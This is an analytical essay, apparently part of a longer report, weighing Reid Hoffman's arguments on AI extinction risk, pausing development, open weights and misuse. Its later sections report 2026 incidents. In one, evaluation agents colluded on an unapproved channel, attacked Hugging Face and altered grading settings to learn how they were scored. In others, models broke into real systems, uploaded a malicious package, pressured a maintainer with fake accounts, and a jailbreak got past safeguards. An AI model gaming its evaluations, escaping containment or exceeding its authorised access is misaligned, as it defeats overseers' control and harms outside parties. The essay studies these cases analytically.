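Hoffman told Raskin that in a classic debate he would say there was no chance of the future Raskin feared, but that he actually thinks the chance is "above zero", which he called stunning. He didn't give a figure, but said the real question is how large the probability is and what people can do to change it.

Hoffman told Raskin that he has massive respect for Geoffrey Hinton, but that nothing justifies a 60 per cent chance of human extinction unless astronomers find a huge asteroid heading straight for Earth. Hinton usually gives a much lower figure. In a BBC interview in December 2024, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Earlier that year, he had said that he thought the risk was more than 50 per cent, but that he gave the lower range to take account of colleagues who were less worried.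 Hoffman's 60 per cent is therefore close to Hinton's personal view. Even if that figure is rejected, the 10 per cent at the bottom of Hinton's usual range is too high for the net-risk argument to work with Ord's numbers.

Hoffman came closest to naming a limit in the 2023 Clearer Thinking interview. He said physicists had warned President Truman of a 1 per cent chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust, and that he "wouldn't have taken a 1% call on that" if he believed the figure. His history is wrong. Some physicists had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it would not, and they had tested one safely before Hiroshima. His answer still suggests that he puts AI's risk well below 1 per cent, or that he would accept a higher risk from AI because, unlike the bomb, it might reduce other existential risks. The second position would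 require the sums above to show a net reduction in risk.

### One traveller and everyone

Hoffman's other comparison, which he gave Liedtke, is the drive to the airport. About 1.25 people die on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a 20-mile drive carries roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of a death. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI, the lowest in the table, is about 15,000 times that.

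He may have meant a lifetime of driving instead, in which case his comparison would look much better. He told Greenberg that cars kill 40,000 Americans a year, which works out to a lifetime risk of a little under 1 per cent. The superforecasters' figure is less than half of that, and most people accept the risk of driving without much thought.

But two risks with the same percentage can be very different dangers. If all 8 billion people took the airport drive, about 2,000 would die, and the survivors might improve the roads. A 1 in 4 million chance of killing everybody also averages 2,000 deaths, but if that happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. Anyone who counts future people should also give this risk far more weight, because extinction would prevent all later generations. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, multiplies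 the chance of a hazard by the value of what it threatens and by how vulnerable that is. He notes that extinction threatens every human life until the sun burns out, though he thinks more mundane harms are far more likely.

The two cases also differ in consent, because a traveller chooses the risk of driving to the airport and gets the benefit, while AI developers choose a risk for billions of people who never agreed to it. Many of those people would also share the benefits of AI.

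### Building later instead of never

In his net-risk argument, Hoffman compares a world with AI to a world without it. Most of his opponents don't want to forgo AI forever, so for them the choice is between building it now and building it later.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks". Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, which people run for as long as they stay in a vulnerable condition, so every extra year adds some danger. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, which people run when they make the transition, and its size depends mainly on how well they have prepared.

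This makes it possible to estimate how much risk delaying AI would add. Ord's estimates for the dangers on Hoffman's list total 3.5 per cent a century, or about 0.035 percentage points a year. Even if AI would eliminate all of them on arrival, a year's delay would add no more than that to the total risk. If the extra year of safety work cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 9.9, humanity would be safer overall. The superforecasters' estimates are much lower, but the proportions are similar.

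So other dangers are a weak reason to hurry, even for somebody who accepts that AI would remove them. Hoffman's better reply is that a pause might fail to make AI safer, or might make it more dangerous by putting careless developers in the lead, which is the selection argument again. If the extra year doesn't make AI safer, it isn't worth even a small risk from those other dangers.

### Patients who are waiting

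Hoffman also argues, more forcefully, that delaying AI prolongs the suffering of people it could have helped sooner. This argument does not depend on asteroids or nuclear war, and it is stronger than his first.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 20 million additional deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

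That is a modest requirement if the risk is 10 per cent, as Ord estimates, but if it is the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the year of waiting would have to remove nearly two-thirds of it, and Hoffman's impatience looks reasonable. Counting future generations makes waiting more attractive again. So does counting years of life instead of lives, because the people medicine saves are older on average.

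The case against a pause also depends on which benefits it would delay. In PBS's *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025), Hoffman called a medical assistant "even more immediate" than his company's search for cancer drugs. He told Raskin that companies could put the assistant on every phone within a few months if governments fixed the liability laws, and that it might reach five billion people. Raskin agreed that medicine is one of the clearest cases for AI, with almost all upside. But if liability law is the obstacle, a pause in training more powerful models would not delay the assistant, because governments could change the law and still restrict training.

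New cures are harder to separate from new AI. Some will come from narrow systems, which do one kind of task and don't need broad abilities or aims of their own. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hoffman described his cancer work to the Council on Foreign Relations as one of many uses of AI beyond language tasks. Narrow systems are much less likely to escape control, though a tool that designs medicines may also help somebody design a poison. Nobody knows how much of the benefit narrow systems can deliver. A general system that can plan and run a whole research programme might find cures that they would miss.

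Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the case for haste more rigorously than Hoffman does. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die anyway. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they live about 1,400 years on average. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected years of life should then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

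The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might live in the future and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The result also assumes that superintelligence could extend lifespans enormously, far more than a medical assistant on a phone could.

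Even in the 2026 paper, Bostrom finds that once he allows for safety work that makes progress over time, the best plan in many of his models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Hoffman has moved a little in this direction. The CEOInterviews.AI profile quotes him saying that developers are now "going around the recursive self-improvement curve", the point where AI builds better AI, and need to make alignment a little better. He prefers to call this steering rather than accelerating or slowing down.

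## Hostile people or AI out of control: Hoffman's ranking and the incidents of 2026

Hoffman worries about AI mainly because of the people who might use it. At the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025, the host asked how Hoffman would regulate AI. He started with what could go seriously wrong, and named rogue states, terrorists and criminals, such as hackers who take down the power grid. He didn't mention AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

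He had given American officials the same priorities two years earlier. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), he told the economist Tyler Cowen about advising Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. He had told them that talk of slowing down was dangerous and that they should watch for "AI in the hands of bad human beings." In 2026 there were serious incidents both with and without hostile people behind them.

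### Rules aimed at bad actors

Hoffman wants each large developer to have a safety plan and a security plan, to say which bad outcomes it tests for, and to be ready to answer the government's questions. Auditors would check the claims, much as they check company accounts. The results would not have to be public, but officials could demand them. He liked similar features of President Biden's executive order, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

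For most other harms he would regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. His example was a company using AI to get more people to smoke, a case where a warning label might be enough. He would reserve outright bans for "really bad harm at scale".

He had suggested a liability rule to Cowen. Developers would run their models through a large standard set of tests, including attempts to get help with making a bomb. The developer would be responsible if its model gave dangerous help in a way the tests covered, and the user would be responsible if they found a trick the tests didn't cover.

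That gives developers a good reason to pass the tests but also a reason to keep the tests few and easy, so somebody else would have to write them. It does little to deter a terrorist who doesn't care about being sued. Hoffman's fees for measured harm, which he illustrated with terrorist videos on social media, have a similar limit. A company can pay a fine for a video but couldn't cover the cost of an engineered pandemic, so preventing the worst misuse depends almost entirely on testing and auditing beforehand.

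### Why he distrusts open weights

Hoffman supports open-source software. He spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and LinkedIn published a lot of its own code. But he thinks the term "open source" is misleading when applied to AI models. Anyone who can read a program's source code can look for flaws and help fix them. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that publishing them lets people use the model but gives them no real help in analysing it. They can also retrain the model to give advice on making and spreading anthrax.

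He overstated the first half of this. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings and run experiments that a chat window doesn't allow. The second half is much stronger. A model's refusals come from its training, so further training can remove them. A developer also can't recall the weights once people have copied them, so open release is a poor fit for iterative deployment, which depends on being able to correct mistakes.

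But his own objection to pause letters applies here too. Even if careful American companies keep their weights private, less careful companies can still publish theirs, and attackers will download those. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had already made restrictions on one powerful Anthropic model pointless. On Uren's reading, the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer think that anyone can keep AI's offensive cyber abilities from malicious people.

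Hoffman is right not to conclude that caution about open weights is foolish, because even a delay of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems. A temporary pause can provide time in the same way, but he gives it much less credit.

### Systems that run themselves

Cowen asked about a bot that nobody owns, released by its creator to earn its own money. Hoffman said people could already build one, but society "shouldn't necessarily allow" it, because nobody knew how safe it would be. He expected an early law to require a responsible person for every AI. Otherwise, somebody whose bot had been hacking could say that it was supposed to be doing marketing and that the hacking had nothing to do with them.

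Cowen doubted that such a law would work. He said the owner might die or go bankrupt, or the bot might run from Estonia behind encryption, and the bots that copied themselves best would spread. Hoffman had little answer to that, but if somebody released a bot that changed itself with nobody watching, he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today." He added that he was thinking of dangers such as hacking, not existential risk.

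By late 2025 Hoffman was discussing control more generally, in the conversation with Aza Raskin that the Center for Humane Technology published. He described the position of researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who want much better control of AI, as being that control might not matter yet but might in three years. He shared the aim of better control, but called complete control a "chimera" because programmers had never made formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what it should, work well even for ordinary software.

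Few safety researchers would insist on complete control. Airlines don't have complete control over their aircraft, but they know roughly how often they fail and why. AI developers don't yet know this about systems that plan their own actions. If perfect control is impossible, it becomes more important to limit what such a system can reach when control fails.

Hoffman accepts this where the stakes are obvious. In Possible's *The AI Kept Choosing War* (2026), his co-host described an experiment at King's College London in which leading AI models played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and fought a full strategic nuclear war in 76 per cent. They never surrendered or accommodated an opponent.

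Hoffman's explanation was that the models had learned from strategy books written to correct human fear and anger, and had absorbed the cold reasoning without the human reluctance it was supposed to balance. He recalled a Soviet officer who refused to believe his instruments when they showed an attack, and he wanted people to stay involved in such decisions. He also backed Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for autonomous decisions to kill, on the ground that the technology wasn't ready.

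In these simulated disasters, the models performed terribly at the job the researchers had given them, but they did not disobey, and no bad actor was involved. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a broader version of this point in *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026). He argues that the biggest threat may be machines that do exactly what people ask, and exploit loopholes in software, finance and tax law along the way. Hoffman's choice between hostile people and rogue machines leaves this danger out.

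### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 11 June 2026 the US government acted on the kind of threat Hoffman puts first. An export-control order suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic took them off the market. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, prompted the order by raising the alarm about a jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way of getting past the model's safeguards). Anthropic was already working on a fix, and many security experts thought the order was disproportionate.

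Six days later, Hoffman told Masters of Scale that this was "broadly bad news". He could see no principle behind the order. The government had already quarrelled with Anthropic, he said, and was now punishing the company without explaining why it spared OpenAI. He allowed that the two companies' models might differ in ways that mattered for cybersecurity. He also saw some good in the news, because he thought governments should watch for major threats, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and intervene when they need to.

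Hoffman invests in Anthropic, so he had a financial reason to dislike the order, but his complaint is fair because a company can't comply with a rule that nobody has stated. He usually wants regulators to respond to harm they have observed, as they did with seat belts, but here he accepted that they may have to act before an attack. To avoid the problem he complained about, his approach would need regulators to decide in advance what evidence justifies pulling a model, who reviews it and how the developer can appeal. Audits could supply some of the evidence.

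### The French attacks and the "cyber hurricane"

In October 2026, attackers made refrigerators heat up in supermarkets across France. Lichtenberg reported in December that France had blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that Iran had denied it. Hoffman said he had no inside information, but that it looked like an Iranian attack, probably carried out with open-weights models stripped of their safety limits.

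He is guessing about AI's role in the attack. If he is right, the case fits his ranking almost perfectly, because a hostile state used a downloadable model in an attack whose victims were ordinary shoppers. But governments have sabotaged each other's equipment by computer for many years, so the attack would support his view of open weights only if investigators found that the attackers had used such a model and that it had made a real difference.

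Hoffman expects much more of this. He predicted that 2027 would be a "cyber hurricane" and said it had already begun. Asked whether AI's skill at mathematics would force people to rewrite the encryption that protects the internet, he put the chance at "above 0%". If AI found a weakness in an encryption method itself, changing the keys (the secret numbers that lock and unlock a message) would not be enough. People would have to replace the methods regularly, and replacing those built into computer chips would take longest.

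Others had made similar forecasts. In March, Otto (2026) interviewed three prominent security experts, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. They said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and that most organisations were unprepared.

Hoffman's remedy is to keep developing AI in cybersecurity and put most of the computing power and effort into defence. He made a similar argument to Cowen in 2023, giving the example of a phone that warns its owner when a call from a child asking for money is probably a fraud. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend AI for defence. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, quotes their advice to use it to find flaws earlier, improve software, spot unusual behaviour and respond faster. He calls the advice excellent and wants people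 to follow it for every risk that AI makes worse.

Others share Hoffman's view on this point, but timing is a harder problem. In the subtitle of his July essay *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*, Hoffman says that AI helps attackers before defenders, and that the years in between are the dangerous ones. A defender has to repair the software, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works somewhere.

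Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in the software a country relies on, and that engineers can repair 60. The list of unrepaired flaws grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year. If defenders use all their extra computing power to search for flaws, the list gets longer. They also have to repair flaws and install the fixes faster, and some of that work depends on people who can't easily switch off a hospital or a cold store.

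This makes Hoffman's case for speed less certain than his case for defence. If each new generation of models helps attackers first, releasing the next one sooner may start a new dangerous period before defenders have ended the last one. Giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else would help, but that means delaying its general release.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected an intrusion in its networks, it tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Open weights helped the victim in this case. Giving verified defenders fuller access to the closed models would have met the same need with less risk, but Hugging Face didn't have that access at the time.

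### The agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running. Nobody had ordered the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

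In a related incident on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

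Anthropic did not put all the blame on the error. It judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate one, in which Mythos 5 made fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer of a software project.)

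The two companies' cases are evidence for somewhat different things. Anthropic's testers had asked the models to attack, and the models attacked the wrong targets. They behaved a bit like a soldier on an exercise who keeps firing after noticing that his targets might be real people. This shows bad judgement about limits more than a hidden aim.

OpenAI's agents came closer to being fully rogue. Their developers wanted them to complete a test, but they targeted the scoring instead. Safety researchers had long warned that training could produce this kind of score-seeking.

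The number of agents involved rules out a single faulty one. But the agents were reading each other's messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds, and their behavior is weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be.

It is unclear whether Hoffman has commented on these break-ins. No post title on his Substack, *Theory of the Game*, from late April to mid-August 2026 mentions them, though his July essay on cyber warfare might. A limited search found no episodes of *Possible* about them.

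### Whether bad actors should come first

Hoffman's ranking is fairly sound as a judgement about harm today. People who mean harm choose targets where they can do damage, and try again when they fail. The rogue agents had narrower aims, and they got out during tests in which people had failed to isolate them properly, a configuration error that developers can fix. Nothing the agents did came close to threatening human survival or showed that an AI could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

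But the incidents make it hard to treat rogue behaviour as remote. Less than a year after Hoffman's conversation with Raskin, systems from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers without a hostile user. Hoffman invests in both companies, and they are the kind of developer he wants in the lead because they take safety seriously. Hacking was also the danger he had in mind from autonomous bots in 2023.

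Hoffman's ranking is weakest for existential risk. Very few states or criminals want to kill everyone, since they would die too. A government that sabotages refrigerators wants to hurt or frighten an enemy and survive. Some terrorists do want mass death, and wars can escalate out of control, so the danger from people is still well above zero. But a rogue AI system could kill everyone without intending to, by pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival. Toby Ord estimates that AI that doesn't share human values poses a much greater existential risk than engineered pandemics, which reverses Hoffman's order.

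Many safety researchers don't think governments have to choose between addressing hostile people and addressing AI out of control, because the two dangers share causes. If a developer can't reliably stop a model from helping criminals, it has failed to make the model keep to its limits, and that failure can matter even when no criminal is involved. Haste makes both dangers worse, which was Raskin's objection to the race between companies and countries. He also warned of "responsibility washing", in which people whose AI agents do damage ask whether it was really their fault.

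Many of the remedies also overlap. Well-defended networks keep out both an Iranian hacker and a runaway agent. Records of what agents do help investigators in both cases. Hoffman's rule that a person must answer for every AI would deal with the excuse Raskin described. His audits could cover both dangers if auditors also asked how developers isolate their agents during tests and who can stop the agents.

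Checking customers and keeping weights private can stop a terrorist from getting a model, but these measures wouldn't have stopped the 2026 agents, which escaped from tests that their own developers were running. Preventing such escapes requires better isolation and, eventually, a way to find out a system's goals before anyone gives it access to anything important.

Hoffman's plan for defence needs this too. An AI that protects a power grid must be able to see most of the network, and it may have to act faster than people can approve each step. An agent with that much access could do great damage if it began pursuing a different goal, so the people who install it need good evidence that it won't.
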